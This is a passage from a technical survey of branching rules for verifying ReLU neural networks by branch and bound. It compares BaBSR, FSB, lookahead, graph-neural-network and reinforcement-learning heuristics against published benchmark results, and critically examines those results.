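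|min(0, −a·b) + s·a·b + s·l·max(−a, 0)|,

where b is the neuron's bias and s = u/(u − l). The last two terms together are −g(inactive), and the first is −max(0, a·b). Since g(active) = g(inactive) + a·b, the formula simplifies to

|max(g(inactive), g(active))|.

The modified score is therefore the larger of the two estimated gains, so B, whose estimates are 1.5 and 0.5, scores higher than A, whose estimates are both 1. BaBSR already uses the smaller estimate.

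The printed version may still be an improvement. BaBSR can reward a predicted drop in the bound, but the modified score avoids this because the larger estimate is never negative. For a neuron with estimates of −5.4 and 0.6, BaBSR gives a score of 5.4 and the modified score is 0.6, which seems more sensible. An implementer who is unsure which version to use could shortlist the best neuron under each, which would add at most one candidate per layer.

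### The OVAL experiment

To compare branching rules, De Palma and colleagues kept the rest of their verifier fixed. They tested the rules on OVAL, a set of CIFAR-10 robustness properties taken from Lu and Kumar's data, with 100 properties for each of three convolutional networks. Base has 3,172 ReLUs, Wide has 6,244 and Deep has 6,756. Every run used Proximal, an iterative solver for the triangle relaxation, and updated the intermediate bounds after each split. Each property had a one-hour limit, and a timeout counted as an hour.

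The table also includes Lu and Kumar's learned rule, a graph neural network (GNN) trained to imitate strong branching. The last column is the mean time divided by the mean number of subproblems.

| Network | Rule | Subproblems | Time | Timeouts | Time per subproblem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | BaBSR | 146,700 | 823 s | 20% | 5.6 ms |
| Base | Modified score | 125,989 | 704 s | 17% | 5.6 ms |
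| Base | GNN | 92,904 | 634 s | 14% | 6.8 ms |
| Base | FSB | 85,434 | 546 s | 12% | 6.4 ms |
| Wide | BaBSR | 67,496 | 524 s | 11% | 7.8 ms |
| Wide | Modified score | 38,477 | 300 s | 6% | 7.8 ms |
| Wide | GNN | 25,337 | 275 s | 6% | 10.8 ms |
| Wide | FSB | 20,324 | 247 s | 6% | 12.2 ms |
| Deep | BaBSR | 15,443 | 234 s | 4% | 15.2 ms |
| Deep | Modified score | 13,573 | 256 s | 4% | 18.9 ms |
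| Deep | GNN | 3,959 | 88 s | 1% | 22.3 ms |
| Deep | FSB | 1,702 | 32 s | 0% | 19.0 ms |

FSB did best on all three networks. Compared with BaBSR, it reduced the mean number of subproblems by 42% on Base, 70% on Wide and 89% on Deep. The real reduction on Base is probably larger, because BaBSR timed out more often, and the count for a timed-out run leaves out the subproblems it had yet to reach.

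Most of the improvement came from testing the candidates. The modified score alone reduced the number of subproblems by 14% on Base, 43% on Wide and 12% on Deep. Adding the shortlist and the child bounds then removed 32%, 47% and 87% of the remaining subproblems, respectively.

FSB's lead over the GNN is clear on Deep but only 8% on Base, which is too small to mean much. The verifier in this experiment ran an extra check that can detect impossible subproblems. Without it, BaBSR needed 166,478 subproblems on Base instead of 146,700. The check is unrelated to branching, but it changed the count by more than the difference between FSB and the GNN. A more practical advantage of FSB is that it needs no training.

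The mean times on Base mostly reflect timeouts. BaBSR's 20 timeouts account for 720 seconds of its 823-second mean, and FSB's 12 timeouts account for 432 seconds of its 546-second mean. Both rules averaged about 130 seconds on the properties they solved, so FSB's advantage on Base was that it solved eight more properties. On Deep, the mean time for solved properties fell from 94 seconds with BaBSR to 32 with FSB.

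De Palma and colleagues report that branching took negligible time under every rule, so choosing a neuron doesn't explain why FSB took longer per subproblem than BaBSR in the last column (14% longer on Base, 57% on Wide and 25% on Deep). Proximal needs many passes through the network for each child, so a couple of dozen extra passes add little time.

Other differences can explain the longer times. On Deep, the modified score took 24% longer per subproblem than BaBSR, although both use a single backward pass. De Palma and colleagues found that it tended to choose neurons in earlier layers, so the verifier had to update more intermediate bounds after each split. Smaller trees may also use the graphics processor less efficiently, because the verifier handles hundreds of subproblems at once and a small tree may not fill the batches.

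FSB's lead may be inflated, because here too Lu and Kumar chose each ε according to how hard the property was for BaBSR. Their selection probably includes some properties that are hard only because BaBSR chooses bad splits on them, and almost any other good rule will do better on those.

### The version in α,β-CROWN

The verifier α,β-CROWN normally uses a variant called kFSB. The documentation for MATLAB's interface to the verifier, MathWorks' *networkVerificationOptions*, describes the main choices as a trade-off between speed and accuracy:

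- BaBSR is fast but less accurate.
- FSB is slow but the most accurate.
- kFSB, the default, is a balance between the two.
- An "intercept-only" version of kFSB is faster but may choose worse splits. Its name suggests that it makes the shortlist from the backup score alone, since that score is based on the intercept of the relaxation's upper line.

The user can set the number of candidates, which is three by default. Three candidates have six children and need six fast bounds, or 12 if the verifier takes three candidates from each of two scores. By default, α,β-CROWN runs 50 rounds of optimization to bound each child of the chosen split, and every round needs at least one pass through the network. Testing the shortlist therefore adds roughly 6% to the 100 or more passes needed for the two children, or 12% with the longer list. A verifier that used a single pass for each child's final bound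 would need three times as many passes for the shortlist as for the two children.

A second setting controls how kFSB combines the two child bounds. The default is the minimum, as in the original FSB, and MathWorks notes that the maximum can work better on some models. On the two-neuron network, however, the maximum would select B.

"FSB" doesn't always refer to the same shortlist. The original method takes up to two neurons from each layer. In *Beta-CROWN*, Wang and colleagues describe it as testing BaBSR's best few candidates, without mentioning layers. A shortlist drawn from the whole network is shorter for deep networks, but its candidates can all come from one layer. Wang and colleagues also describe branching rules as generally independent of the bounding method, but FSB did worse than BaBSR in a verifier that used multi-neuron constraints, as a later section explains.

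### Looking two splits ahead

FSB tests only the immediate effect of a split. Davis and colleagues extend the idea to several splits in a row and call the result lookahead branching, a term from solvers for logical formulas. The procedure works as follows:

1. A cheap score selects the candidates.
2. For each candidate, the verifier saves its current state, fixes the neuron in one phase and updates the bounds.
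3. An ordinary branching rule picks a second neuron in that child, and the verifier splits it too. This continues to a set depth.
4. The verifier scores each subproblem at the final depth, then restores the saved state and does the same for the other phase.
5. It combines the scores for each candidate into one number and splits the neuron with the highest.

FSB corresponds to a depth of one at every decision in the tree. Davis and colleagues use a depth of two, but only near the root.

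Lookahead to depth d simulates 2^(d+1) − 2 subproblems per candidate, which is two at depth one, six at depth two and 14 at depth three. With 10 candidates and a depth of two, each decision takes 60 simulated subproblems. The top five levels of a tree contain up to 31 decisions, so lookahead at those levels adds at most 1,860 simulated subproblems.

The printed pseudocode has a mistake in the condition for picking the second neuron. It picks this neuron only when one level of depth remains, but the next step then scores the subproblem without splitting it. When two levels remain, it picks no neuron but then tries to split one. The condition should be "if more than one level remains".

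Davis and colleagues score the simulated subproblems differently in the two verifiers they tested. In Marabou, they count the neurons that have become stable in each subproblem and combine the counts with the balance formula from the first section, a·b/(a + b + 1). At a depth of two, they apply the formula to the counts from each pair of final subproblems, then to the two results.

Applying the formula twice heavily penalizes imbalance. Suppose one candidate fixes 20 other neurons in three of its four final subproblems and none in the fourth. One of its pairs scores 9.8 and the other scores 0, so its overall score is 0. A candidate that fixes one neuron in each of the four scores 0.07 and ranks higher. Adding one to every count would prevent this. A subproblem that closes during the simulation should get the highest possible score, even if few neurons have become stable, because it needs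 no further work.

The score for α,β-CROWN uses continuous measures of progress instead of counts:

S0 + λ · (S⁺ · S⁻)/(S⁺ + S⁻ + 1).

S0 is the immediate score of the split, and S⁺ and S⁻ are the scores of its two children. The discount λ, set to 0.5 in the experiments, controls how much the children's scores count. A candidate with an immediate score of 3 and child scores of 2 and 2 gets 3.4 overall. Another with an immediate score of 2 and child scores of 10 and 10 gets 4.4, so lookahead would select it, while a one-step rule would select the first.

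This formula depends on the scale of the scores because of the 1 in the denominator. If all three scores are 10, the second level adds 24% to the immediate score. If all three are 0.1, it adds 4%. If the scores scale with f, multiplying f by a constant could therefore change which neuron the verifier picks. Davis and colleagues list possible inputs to the individual scores, such as the width of a neuron's range, its distance from zero and its estimated influence on f, but don't give an exact formula, so reproducing the rule requires their published code.

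### Lemmas from simulated splits

Testing a split can also produce information that remains useful if the verifier ends up splitting a different neuron. Every input belongs to one of the two children, so a limit that holds in both children also holds in the parent. For any other neuron, the new limits are

l(new) = min(l(inactive), l(active)) and u(new) = max(u(inactive), u(active)),

where "inactive" and "active" refer to the phase of the simulated neuron. If l(new) ≥ 0, the other neuron must be active, and if u(new) ≤ 0, it must be inactive. The verifier can then fix its phase without a split. Davis and colleagues call these results lemmas and apply them to the current subproblem.

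The pair of identical neurons from the section on BaBSR gives a simple example. Suppose that a later neuron T has the pre-activation

0.2 + ReLU(x) − ReLU(x),

with x between −1 and 1. The relaxation treats the two copies separately, so T appears to range from −0.3 to 0.7 and is unstable. If the verifier simulates a split on the first copy and updates the bounds, the second copy becomes stable too, and the pre-activation of T is exactly 0.2 in both children. T is therefore always active in the parent. This is a stronger result than a dependency, which fixes a neuron in only one phase of another.

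Here too, an implementer should follow the theorem rather than the proof sketch below it, which reverses the minimum and maximum. Taking the higher of the two children's lower limits would be wrong, because that limit may hold in only one child. The verifier can, however, take the tightest limits across candidates, since each candidate's combined limits are valid for the whole parent.

Davis and colleagues use the lemmas in Marabou but turn them off in α,β-CROWN. They say that fixing phases this way is unsound with CROWN or α-CROWN (which optimizes the slopes of the lower lines) because tighter limits can lead to looser bounds, as mentioned in the first section.

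For a neuron with l = −1 and u = 0.9, for example, CROWN uses a lower line with slope 0, so the output is at least 0. If the verifier raises l to −0.8, u exceeds −l and the slope changes to 1, so at z = −0.8 the line allows an output as low as −0.8.

But the second bound is still valid, though looser. The real output is 0, which satisfies both bounds. Wang and colleagues state that any slope from 0 to 1 gives a valid bound, so the limits computed in the two children remain valid, as does their combination. The theorem fails only in its guarantee that the new limits are never worse than the old ones. A verifier can keep whichever limit is tighter, and it should then be able to use the lemmas with CROWN too. A better reason to leave them out might be the time needed to update the intermediate bounds in every simulated child.

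### Results in Marabou

Marabou runs on CPUs and combines bound propagation with linear programs. Davis and colleagues chose 10 candidates by polarity and simulated splits to a depth of two on the top five levels of the tree. They used either BaBSR or pseudo-impact to choose the second neuron in each simulation and to choose splits in the rest of the search. The table adds the lookahead results to the numbers of solved problems from the previous section.

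| Benchmark | Problems | BaBSR | BaBSR with lookahead | Pseudo-impact | Pseudo-impact with lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural activation patterns (NAP) | 235 | 30 | 47 | 19 | 24 |
| Networks in computer systems (NN4Sys) | 120 | 80 | 80 | 82 | 94 |
| MNIST, 20 layers of 20 | 500 | 183 | 192 | 130 | 141 |
| MNIST, 2 layers of 256 | 500 | 370 | 369 | 405 | 407 |
| MNIST, 4 layers of 256 | 500 | 281 | 286 | 298 | 295 |
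| MNIST, 6 layers of 256 | 500 | 248 | 254 | 240 | 240 |

The paper reports up to 57% more solved problems, a figure that comes from the NAP benchmark, where adding lookahead to BaBSR raised the number solved from 30 to 47. Over all the benchmarks, lookahead solved 36 more problems (3%) than BaBSR alone and 27 more (2%) than pseudo-impact alone. On the MNIST networks with layers of 256 neurons, lookahead made almost no difference.

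Lookahead was surprisingly fast on NAP. The 47 problems it solved took a mean of 3.7 seconds each, or about 174 seconds in total, so those that BaBSR couldn't solve in 30 minutes took lookahead at most about 10 seconds each on average. Either a few good choices near the root were enough to finish these proofs, or the search found a short route by chance.

Tests with other settings make luck seem more likely. The table below shows how many NAP problems were solved with BaBSR for different values of a setting D, using 10 candidates.

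| D | 1 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAP problems solved | 36 | 36 | 47 | 36 | 36 | 45 |

There is no obvious reason why a value of 5 should solve 11 more problems than either 4 or 6. All the settings solved more problems than the 30 that BaBSR solved, so lookahead probably helps on NAP, but a gain of six problems looks more typical than the gain of 17 in the main results. Increasing the number of candidates from 10 to 20 reduced the total solved from 47 to 39, and reducing it to 5 left the total at 47.

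D is probably the number of levels on which lookahead runs, although Davis and colleagues label it the lookahead depth. The run with D = 5 has the same results as the main experiment, which they describe as using a depth of two on the top five levels. A true depth of 10 would also mean simulating about 20,000 subproblems for a single decision, which is hard to reconcile with a mean time of 5.1 seconds per solved problem. If this reading is right, none of these tests varied the depth of the simulation.

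The lemmas did not change the number of NAP problems solved. On NN4Sys, they reduced the mean time for lookahead with BaBSR from 147.6 seconds to 114.9, with 80 problems solved either way. BaBSR without lookahead took 127.1 seconds. So on this benchmark, choosing splits by lookahead took more time than it saved, and the improvement over BaBSR alone came from the lemmas.

Davis and colleagues also give the overhead for one easy and one hard problem. On the easy one, from NAP, lookahead increased the time from 0.22 seconds to 2.48, of which the simulations took 2.17. On the hard one, from NN4Sys, the simulations took 7 seconds and the total time fell from 538 seconds to 66. A verifier could avoid the overhead on easy problems by running the ordinary rule for a second or two, then starting again with lookahead if the proof isn't finished.

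### Results in α,β-CROWN

In α,β-CROWN, lookahead was compared with FSB instead of BaBSR. Lookahead used 15 candidates, chosen by their BaBSR scores, for the first five rounds of branching, and FSB took over after that. On 1,072 robustness problems for six image classifiers, lookahead solved 619 and FSB solved 617. Lookahead reduced the mean time on solved problems by 4% to 22%, depending on the network.

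Many of these problems never reached the branching stage, because an attack found a counterexample or the first bound was already good enough. The next table covers only true properties that needed branching. It gives the mean time in seconds for FSB alone and for lookahead in the first one, five or 10 rounds. (The printed table appears to have the times for the first two networks the wrong way round, and they are corrected here.)

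| Network | FSB only | 1 round | 5 rounds | 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR100 | 23.3 | 20.4 | 19.6 | 21.5 |
| CIFAR10-ResNet | 69.5 | 64.2 | 64.3 | 57.3 |
| CNN-A-Mix | 19.1 | 16.2 | 15.1 | 15.0 |
| CNN-B-Adv | 19.8 | 17.2 | 16.5 | 16.9 |
| CNN-A-Adv | 14.8 | 11.9 | 11.5 | 13.7 |
| TinyImageNet | 26.1 | 24.7 | 22.7 | 24.9 |

Five rounds of lookahead cut the times by 8% to 22%. (The paper's column of speedups doesn't match the times next to it.) On five of the six networks, one round gave at least 70% of that improvement, which supports the idea that the first split matters most. Going from five rounds to ten made the verifier slower on four networks.

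These results don't show that looking two splits ahead caused the speedup. Lookahead tested 15 candidates, while FSB usually tests three in this verifier, and the two methods also score candidates differently. A longer shortlist near the root might have given the same speedup at a depth of one, with a third as many simulated subproblems. Davis and colleagues didn't run that comparison in α,β-CROWN. They also don't report the number of subproblems, so readers can't tell how much smaller the trees were.

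## Learning the choice with neural networks

FSB computes real child bounds at every decision. An alternative is to run strong branching on practice problems in advance and train a neural network to predict which splits it would rank highest. Lu and Kumar did this in 2019, and their method needed roughly half as many branches as BaBSR. A more recent rule, by Swisa and Katz, learns from existing heuristics and from the size of the search trees that its own choices produce.

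A bad prediction from a learned branching rule can make the search longer, but it can't make a proof wrong. Whichever neuron the verifier splits, the two subproblems together contain every input of the parent, and the bounding method still has to verify both.

### The verified network as a graph

A graph neural network (GNN) takes as input a graph, which is a set of nodes joined by edges. Lu and Kumar use the network being verified as the graph. Each input, each hidden neuron and the output f is a node, and each edge carries the weight of its connection. A neuron's pre-activation and output share one node, because the looseness of the relaxation depends on both.

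The two-neuron network f = 3.6 − ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2 + 1) gives a graph with five nodes: x1, x2, A, B and f. Both edges into A have weight 1, the edges into B have weights 1 and −1, and both edges into f have weight −1.

Each node also has a few numbers called features. For a hidden neuron, these include the limits l and u, the bias, and the neuron's values in the primal and dual solutions of the linear program that bounds the subproblem. The primal solution is the point where the relaxed minimum occurs. The dual solution measures how strongly each constraint affects the bound. The next table gives some of the features at the root of the example.

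| Feature | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Limits l and u | −2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| Bias | 0 | 1 |
| Pre-activation at the relaxed minimum | 0 | 3 |
| Output at the relaxed minimum | 1 | 3 |

BaBSR doesn't use the last two rows, which show that A's relaxation is off by 1 at the relaxed minimum and B's is exact. Li and colleagues later built a score by hand from nearly the same comparison. A GNN can learn from examples to make this comparison and to combine it with the other features.

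### One sweep forward and one sweep back

The GNN stores a list of numbers for each node, called an embedding, which starts at zero. It updates the embeddings in two sweeps.

1. The forward sweep goes from the inputs to f, one layer at a time. A small neural network computes each node's embedding from its features and the embeddings of the layer before it, using the edge weights.
2. The backward sweep returns from f to the inputs. Each node's embedding now also takes in information from the layer after it.
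3. Another small network converts the embedding of each hidden neuron into a score, and the verifier splits the unstable neuron with the highest score.

Many GNNs update all their nodes at once, so information travels only one edge per round and needs ten rounds to cross ten layers. The two sweeps, one in each direction, each cross the whole network, much as a verifier's bound computations do.

The backward sweep matters for networks like the earlier example, where splitting P = ReLU(x1) settled both Q and R. P's own limits don't show that two later neurons depend on it, but the backward sweep brings information about Q and R to P, including how close their upper limits are to zero. The GNN could therefore learn that P is a better split than its local scores suggest.

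The GNN uses the same update networks for every hidden layer of the network being verified, so its number of trained parameters doesn't depend on that network's size. A user can therefore train the GNN on one network and run it on a wider or deeper one.

### Turning child bounds into a training target

The GNN needs a measure of how good each split really is. Lu and Kumar use the capped average from the first section, which they call the relative improvement m. If L is the lower bound of the subproblem and L1 and L2 are the bounds of its children, then

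m = (min(L1, 0) + min(L2, 0) − 2L)/(−2L).

L is negative, because otherwise the verifier wouldn't need to split. The value of m is 1 if both children close and 0 if neither bound rises.

In the example, L is −0.4. Splitting A gives children with bounds of 0.6 and 0.1. Positive bounds count as zero, so m = 0.8/0.8 = 1. Splitting B gives bounds of 2.1 and −0.4, so m = (0 − 0.4 + 0.8)/0.8 = 0.5. If the constant in f is 3.4 instead of 3.6, splitting A no longer closes both children, and A's m falls to 0.92 while B's stays at 0.5.

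For the network with P, Q and R, the root bound is −3.5. Splitting P closes both children, so P gets m = 1. Splitting Q or R leaves each child with a bound of −0.5, so both get m = 0.86. Unlike BaBSR, m ranks P first, because it uses the actual child bounds, which include the full effect of each split.

The measure can give quite different splits the same score. Splitting B has an m of 0.5, closing one child and leaving the other as hard as its parent. A split that raised both bounds from −0.4 to −0.2 would also have an m of 0.5, but it would leave two open subproblems, each halfway to a proof.

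### Learning a ranking instead of exact values

A verifier uses only the best candidate, so the GNN only has to score better splits higher, not predict m itself. Comparing every pair of candidates would be wasteful, since 1,300 unstable neurons form about 844,000 pairs and many are almost equally good to split. Forcing the GNN to reproduce tiny differences between them could also harm its training.

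Lu and Kumar therefore sort the candidates into a small number of classes according to m and compare only candidates from different classes. If neuron j belongs to a higher class than neuron i, and their scores are s_j and s_i, the pair contributes

max(0, 1 − (s_j − s_i))

to the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce. The contribution is zero once the better neuron leads by at least 1. Training minimizes the average over all such pairs, plus a standard penalty on large parameters. This is called a hinge rank loss.

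Suppose that P is in a higher class than Q and R, and that the GNN scores them at 1.2, 0.9 and −0.1. P scores 0.3 above Q, so that pair adds 0.7 to the loss. P scores 1.3 above R, so that pair adds nothing. Q and R are in the same class, so they form no pair. The average loss over the two pairs is 0.35, and the next training step will push the scores of P and Q further apart.

### Collecting the labels

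Lu and Kumar took their training problems from 565 images and used the Base network, the CIFAR-10 classifier with 3,172 ReLUs. They ran branch and bound on robustness properties of these images and, at the resulting subproblems, recorded the actual bounds of the children produced by candidate splits.

To save time, they tested only about 140 of the roughly 1,300 unstable neurons in each subproblem. Training can tolerate the missing labels because the loss needs only enough good and bad candidates to compare, and the trained GNN can still score every neuron. But if the best splits often lie outside the tested subset, the GNN never learns to recognize them.

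### Recovering from a bad prediction

Because a child subproblem resembles its parent, the GNN can fail repeatedly in the same part of a tree. Lu and Kumar handle this by checking m after each split the GNN proposes. If the improvement is below a set threshold, the verifier uses a fast heuristic to choose the split instead. The heuristic's split usually changes the subproblem enough for the GNN to choose well again at the next step.

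This fall-back rule also supplies new training examples. Whenever the heuristic replaces the GNN's choice, the GNN has apparently ranked two neurons in the wrong order. To correct this order, the online version of the method immediately updates the GNN, using a loss equal to the score of the GNN's choice minus the score of the heuristic's choice. These updates adapt the GNN to the property being verified.

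The printed loss has another term, meant to strengthen the correction when the heuristic's split was much better. This term does not depend on the GNN's parameters, so it raises the loss but leaves the gradient unchanged and has no effect on training. Multiplying the score difference by a factor greater than 1 would strengthen the correction as intended.

### How much the GNN reduced the search

Lu and Kumar tested the GNN on properties of the Base network, which they had grouped into easy, medium and hard by BaBSR's solving time. The table gives the mean number of branches.

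| Properties | BaBSR | GNN | GNN with online learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 579 | 286 | 253 |
| Medium | 1,405 | 583 | 502 |
| Hard | 2,494 | 995 | 814 |

The GNN reduced the number of branches by 51% on easy properties, 59% on medium ones and 60% on hard ones. The larger reductions on medium and hard properties are encouraging because the GNN was trained on easy ones. Online learning removed 12% to 18% of the remaining branches. It helped most on hard properties, where a long search gives the GNN more mistakes to learn from.

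These means include only properties that every method solved, which leaves out the most difficult cases. Lu and Kumar average their reported times over all properties, including timeouts, so dividing those times by these means doesn't give an accurate time per branch for the hard group.

Running time also fell by about half, because choosing a neuron took little of it. The GNN needed about 0.02 seconds per decision, while a single linear program took about 1.1 seconds. Even a rule ten times slower than the GNN would have been worthwhile if it halved the number of branches.

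On the small MNIST network with 1,226 ReLUs, where bounding is faster, the GNN reduced the number of branches by 42% but the time by only 29%, because each branch took 0.40 seconds instead of BaBSR's 0.33. Running the GNN can account for only part of the extra 0.07 seconds. The fall-back rule may account for some of the rest, since the verifier has to bound more children whenever the rule replaces a split.

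Bounding a subproblem on a graphics processor can take only a few milliseconds, so choosing each split separately, at 20 milliseconds per choice, would take longer than the bounding. De Palma and colleagues avoided this by processing many subproblems together. On Base, their verifier took only 1.2 milliseconds longer per subproblem with the GNN than with BaBSR.

### Transfer to wider and deeper networks

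Lu and Kumar also ran the GNN on the Wide and Deep networks, which have about twice as many ReLUs as Base, without retraining it. They report improvements similar to those on Base. In the later OVAL experiment, the GNN also improved on BaBSR across all three networks, reducing the mean number of subproblems by 37% on Base, 62% on Wide and 74% on Deep. The reduction on Deep may be larger partly because BaBSR does so badly there, and timeouts probably hide some of the reduction on Base.

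However, all three networks classify CIFAR-10 images and have similar convolutional layers. Lu and Kumar found no such transfer from CIFAR-10 to MNIST. Changing the data set alters the input ranges, the weights and the typical sizes of the bounds, which are all features given to the GNN. Davis and colleagues write that learned rules are hard to compare directly with general-purpose heuristics, partly because learned rules depend on their training data and must be trained offline.

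### Why a change of bounding method calls for new training

The label m depends on how the verifier computes child bounds. If the verifier recomputes the limits of later neurons after each split, splitting P closes both children in the example and P has an m of 1. If it keeps the limits from the root, the bound on P's inactive child stays at −3.5 and P's m falls to 0.5, while Q and R still have 0.86. A GNN trained with the first verifier would learn to choose P, which is the wrong choice for the second.

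The features also depend on the bounding method. A linear programming solver provides the exact point that minimizes the relaxed problem, but a faster method may provide only an approximation, or a value with a different meaning. The GNN would then receive inputs unlike those it was trained on, even for the same network and property.

Jaeckle, Lu and Kumar (2021), in *Neural Network Branch-and-Bound for Neural Network Verification*, retrained the branching GNN when they replaced the bounding method. Their verifier computes bounds with a second GNN, which outputs a solution to the dual of the relaxed problem, so a poor output makes the bound looser but not wrong.

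Either GNN alone reduced verification time, and the combination worked best, halving both the number of branches and the time compared with several leading verifiers of the period. Adding the branching GNN to the verifier that had only the bounding GNN improved results with the bounding method unchanged, so learned choices still helped when the bounds no longer came from slow linear programs.

### Learning from the size of the tree

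Strong branching looks only one split ahead, and a network trained to imitate it has the same limitation. Reinforcement learning can take later splits into account because it trains an agent, a program that chooses actions, using rewards or penalties that may arrive long after the action.

Maya Swisa and Guy Katz apply this to the Marabou verifier in *Learning to Split*. Like the branching GNN of Jaeckle and colleagues, their agent chooses the neuron to split, but the experiments compare it only with Marabou's existing heuristics.

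The agent's state describes the current subproblem. For each ReLU, it contains the bounds l and u, whether the phase is fixed, and three existing scores (polarity, BaBSR and the violation that Marabou uses in its sum of infeasibilities). It also contains the number of undecided neurons, the depth in the tree and the number of splits so far. An action selects an undecided neuron and one of its phases, so N undecided neurons give 2N possible actions. Trying the right phase first can speed up the search for a counterexample, but a proof has to close both phases.

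Swisa and Katz first gave the agent a penalty of 1 for every split, but this didn't guide it well. They then made the penalty depend on the subtree below the split. If k neurons are undecided before the split, a complete subtree would contain 2ᵏ − 1 splits. Once the verifier has finished the subtree, the agent receives the reward

R = −(splits actually made)/(2ᵏ − 1).

With three undecided neurons, the reward is −3/7 for a subtree that needs three splits and −1/7 for a subtree that closes after one.

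This works for small k, but the denominator soon becomes enormous. With 20 undecided neurons, a subtree of 1,000 splits gives a reward of about −0.001. With 100, a million splits give about −10⁻²⁴, which is effectively zero. The penalty can therefore guide the agent near the bottom of a tree, but higher up it barely distinguishes good choices from bad ones. A logarithmic penalty, such as −log2(1 + splits)/k, would avoid this problem and keep the same range from 0 to −1. With 100 undecided neurons, it would give −0.10 for a thousand splits and −0.20 for a million.

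### Starting from existing heuristics

The agent learns Q(s, a), an estimate of the total reward that follows from taking action a in state s, with each later reward multiplied by another factor of 0.9. After each step, training moves this estimate toward the reward just received plus 0.9 times the estimated value of the best next action. The method, Double DQN, uses one network to choose that next action and another to evaluate it, because a single network doing both tends to overestimate the value of the action it selects.

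Training from scratch took too much computation and gave no overall improvement. Swisa and Katz therefore began with demonstrations, which are records of Marabou running with existing heuristics. During this stage, an added imitation loss trains the agent to assign the demonstrated action a higher value than the alternatives, by a set margin. The agent later chooses its own splits and learns from the results, while the weight of the imitation loss gradually falls. Since the tree-size penalty is weak near the top of the search tree, the demonstrations probably provide most of the guidance there.

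Training covered 5,000 steps with demonstrations and 40,000 without, and took about two hours on one processor. In the second stage, the agent sometimes explores by choosing a random action. The probability of doing so starts at 1 and falls by 5% each "iteration" to a minimum of 0.05. If an iteration is one step, the probability reaches its minimum after 59 of the 40,000 steps. If it is an epoch of 1,000 steps, the probability is still about 0.13 at the end of training. These schedules differ so much that anyone reproducing the method would need to check the published code.

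In the experiments, every rule, including the agent's learned policy, uses pseudo-impact for the first three levels of the tree, so that the comparison isolates the later choices. Pseudo-impact has little data at that point, which is why Wu and colleagues use a fixed order there instead. The setup is fair to all the rules, but the learned policy can't improve the splits that affect the most subproblems.

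### Less time but more iterations

The tests used the ACAS Xu networks for aircraft collision avoidance. The first set of queries checked four safety properties on each of 45 networks. The second set checked whether one network's advice stayed the same under small input changes, using 1,000 starting points and three sizes of change. Swisa and Katz trained a separate agent for each set and limited each query to one hour. In the table, a timeout counts as one hour.

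| Queries | Rule | Solved | Mean time | Mean iterations | Time per iteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety (170) | Learned policy | 147 | 693 s | 838,987 | 0.83 ms |
| Safety (170) | BaBSR | 145 | 776 s | 779,218 | 1.00 ms |
| Safety (170) | Polarity | 143 | 771 s | 795,487 | 0.97 ms |
| Safety (170) | Pseudo-impact | 107 | 1,347 s | 1,183,587 | 1.14 ms |
| Robustness (2,970) | Learned policy | 2,848 | 328 s | 235,691 | 1.39 ms |
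| Robustness (2,970) | BaBSR | 2,794 | 377 s | 265,503 | 1.42 ms |
| Robustness (2,970) | Polarity | 2,826 | 349 s | 222,904 | 1.57 ms |
| Robustness (2,970) | Pseudo-impact | 2,407 | 750 s | 732,681 | 1.02 ms |

The learned policy solved the most queries in both sets and had the lowest mean time. However, it solved only two more queries than the best alternative out of 170 in one set, and 22 more out of 2,970 in the other. With one trained agent per set, the results don't show how much another training run might differ.

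The abstract also reports a substantial reduction in iterations, but the table only partly supports this. On the safety queries, the policy used 8% more iterations than BaBSR and 5% more than polarity. On the robustness queries, it used 11% fewer than BaBSR but 6% more than polarity. Only pseudo-impact needed more iterations than the policy on both sets of queries.

The policy's advantage on the safety queries therefore came from shorter iterations. It can't have chosen neurons faster, since it takes the BaBSR and polarity scores as inputs and then also evaluates a neural network. An iteration here is one pass through Marabou's main loop, not one subproblem, and the work in each pass can vary. The policy may have produced subproblems that were easier to process, even if it didn't produce fewer.

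Timeouts make the iteration counts still harder to interpret. They account for about 487 of the policy's 693 seconds on the safety queries, so most of its iterations probably come from runs that never finished. A verifier with shorter iterations completes more of them before the one-hour limit, so the policy's higher count doesn't prove that it would need larger trees to finish the same proofs.

The policy's lead over polarity in mean time on this set also came entirely from having fewer timeouts. Both averaged about 237 seconds on the queries they solved, but the policy solved four more. About half of the policy's 83-second advantage over BaBSR came from having two fewer timeouts.

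The robustness results are also uncertain because the query counts don't match. Swisa and Katz say they trained on about 5% of the queries and tested on the rest. This would leave about 2,850 of the 3,000 robustness queries for testing, but the table counts 2,970. Either training used fewer queries than stated or the test set includes some training queries. The safety set doesn't have this discrepancy.

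For comparison, nnenum solved all the collision avoidance problems from the 2020 competition in a mean of 1.8 seconds in Kouvaros and Lomuscio's tests. The hardware and the exact problems differ, but a user who only wants to verify these networks would probably gain far more by switching verifiers than by training a policy for Marabou.

### When training pays for itself

Training saves time overall once the verifier has run more than the break-even number of queries, which is the training time divided by the mean time saved per query. The following break-even numbers for the two-hour policy are based on the reported means.

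| Queries | Compared with | Time saved per query | Queries to recover two hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | BaBSR | 83 s | 87 |
| Safety | Polarity | 79 s | 92 |
| Robustness | BaBSR | 48 s | 150 |
| Robustness | Polarity | 21 s | 351 |

A company that checks thousands of input regions on one fixed network could therefore benefit, but someone with a dozen properties to prove wouldn't. The training set can be small, and the safety experiment used only about ten queries. But the state lists features for each neuron, which suits networks with identical layers. Swisa and Katz leave transfer to networks of other shapes for future work, so a new architecture may require retraining.

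The GNN took much longer to prepare. Jaeckle and colleagues report that generating the labels took under 24 hours on ten CPUs and training took another six hours, for a total of up to 246 hours of machine time. Their appendix lists 23,881 training samples at 200 seconds each, or about 1,330 hours for the labels alone. This is consistent with the reported label-generation time only if each "CPU" had five or six cores.

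If these time estimates also apply to Lu and Kumar's original GNN, and each branch takes about a second, the GNN saves about 820 seconds on a medium property compared with BaBSR. It would need about 1,100 such properties to recover 246 hours, or about 5,800 if the larger estimate is right. Transfer from Base to Wide and Deep matters because the time is easier to justify when spread over several networks.

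Faster bounding lets the verifier generate training labels in less time, but it reduces the time saved by each avoided branch. The alternatives to learned heuristics have also improved. FSB built smaller trees than the GNN on all three OVAL networks, and De Palma and colleagues point out that it does so without the large amount of offline training the GNN needs. The GNN saved no time over FSB on these networks, so it could not make up for the time spent training it.

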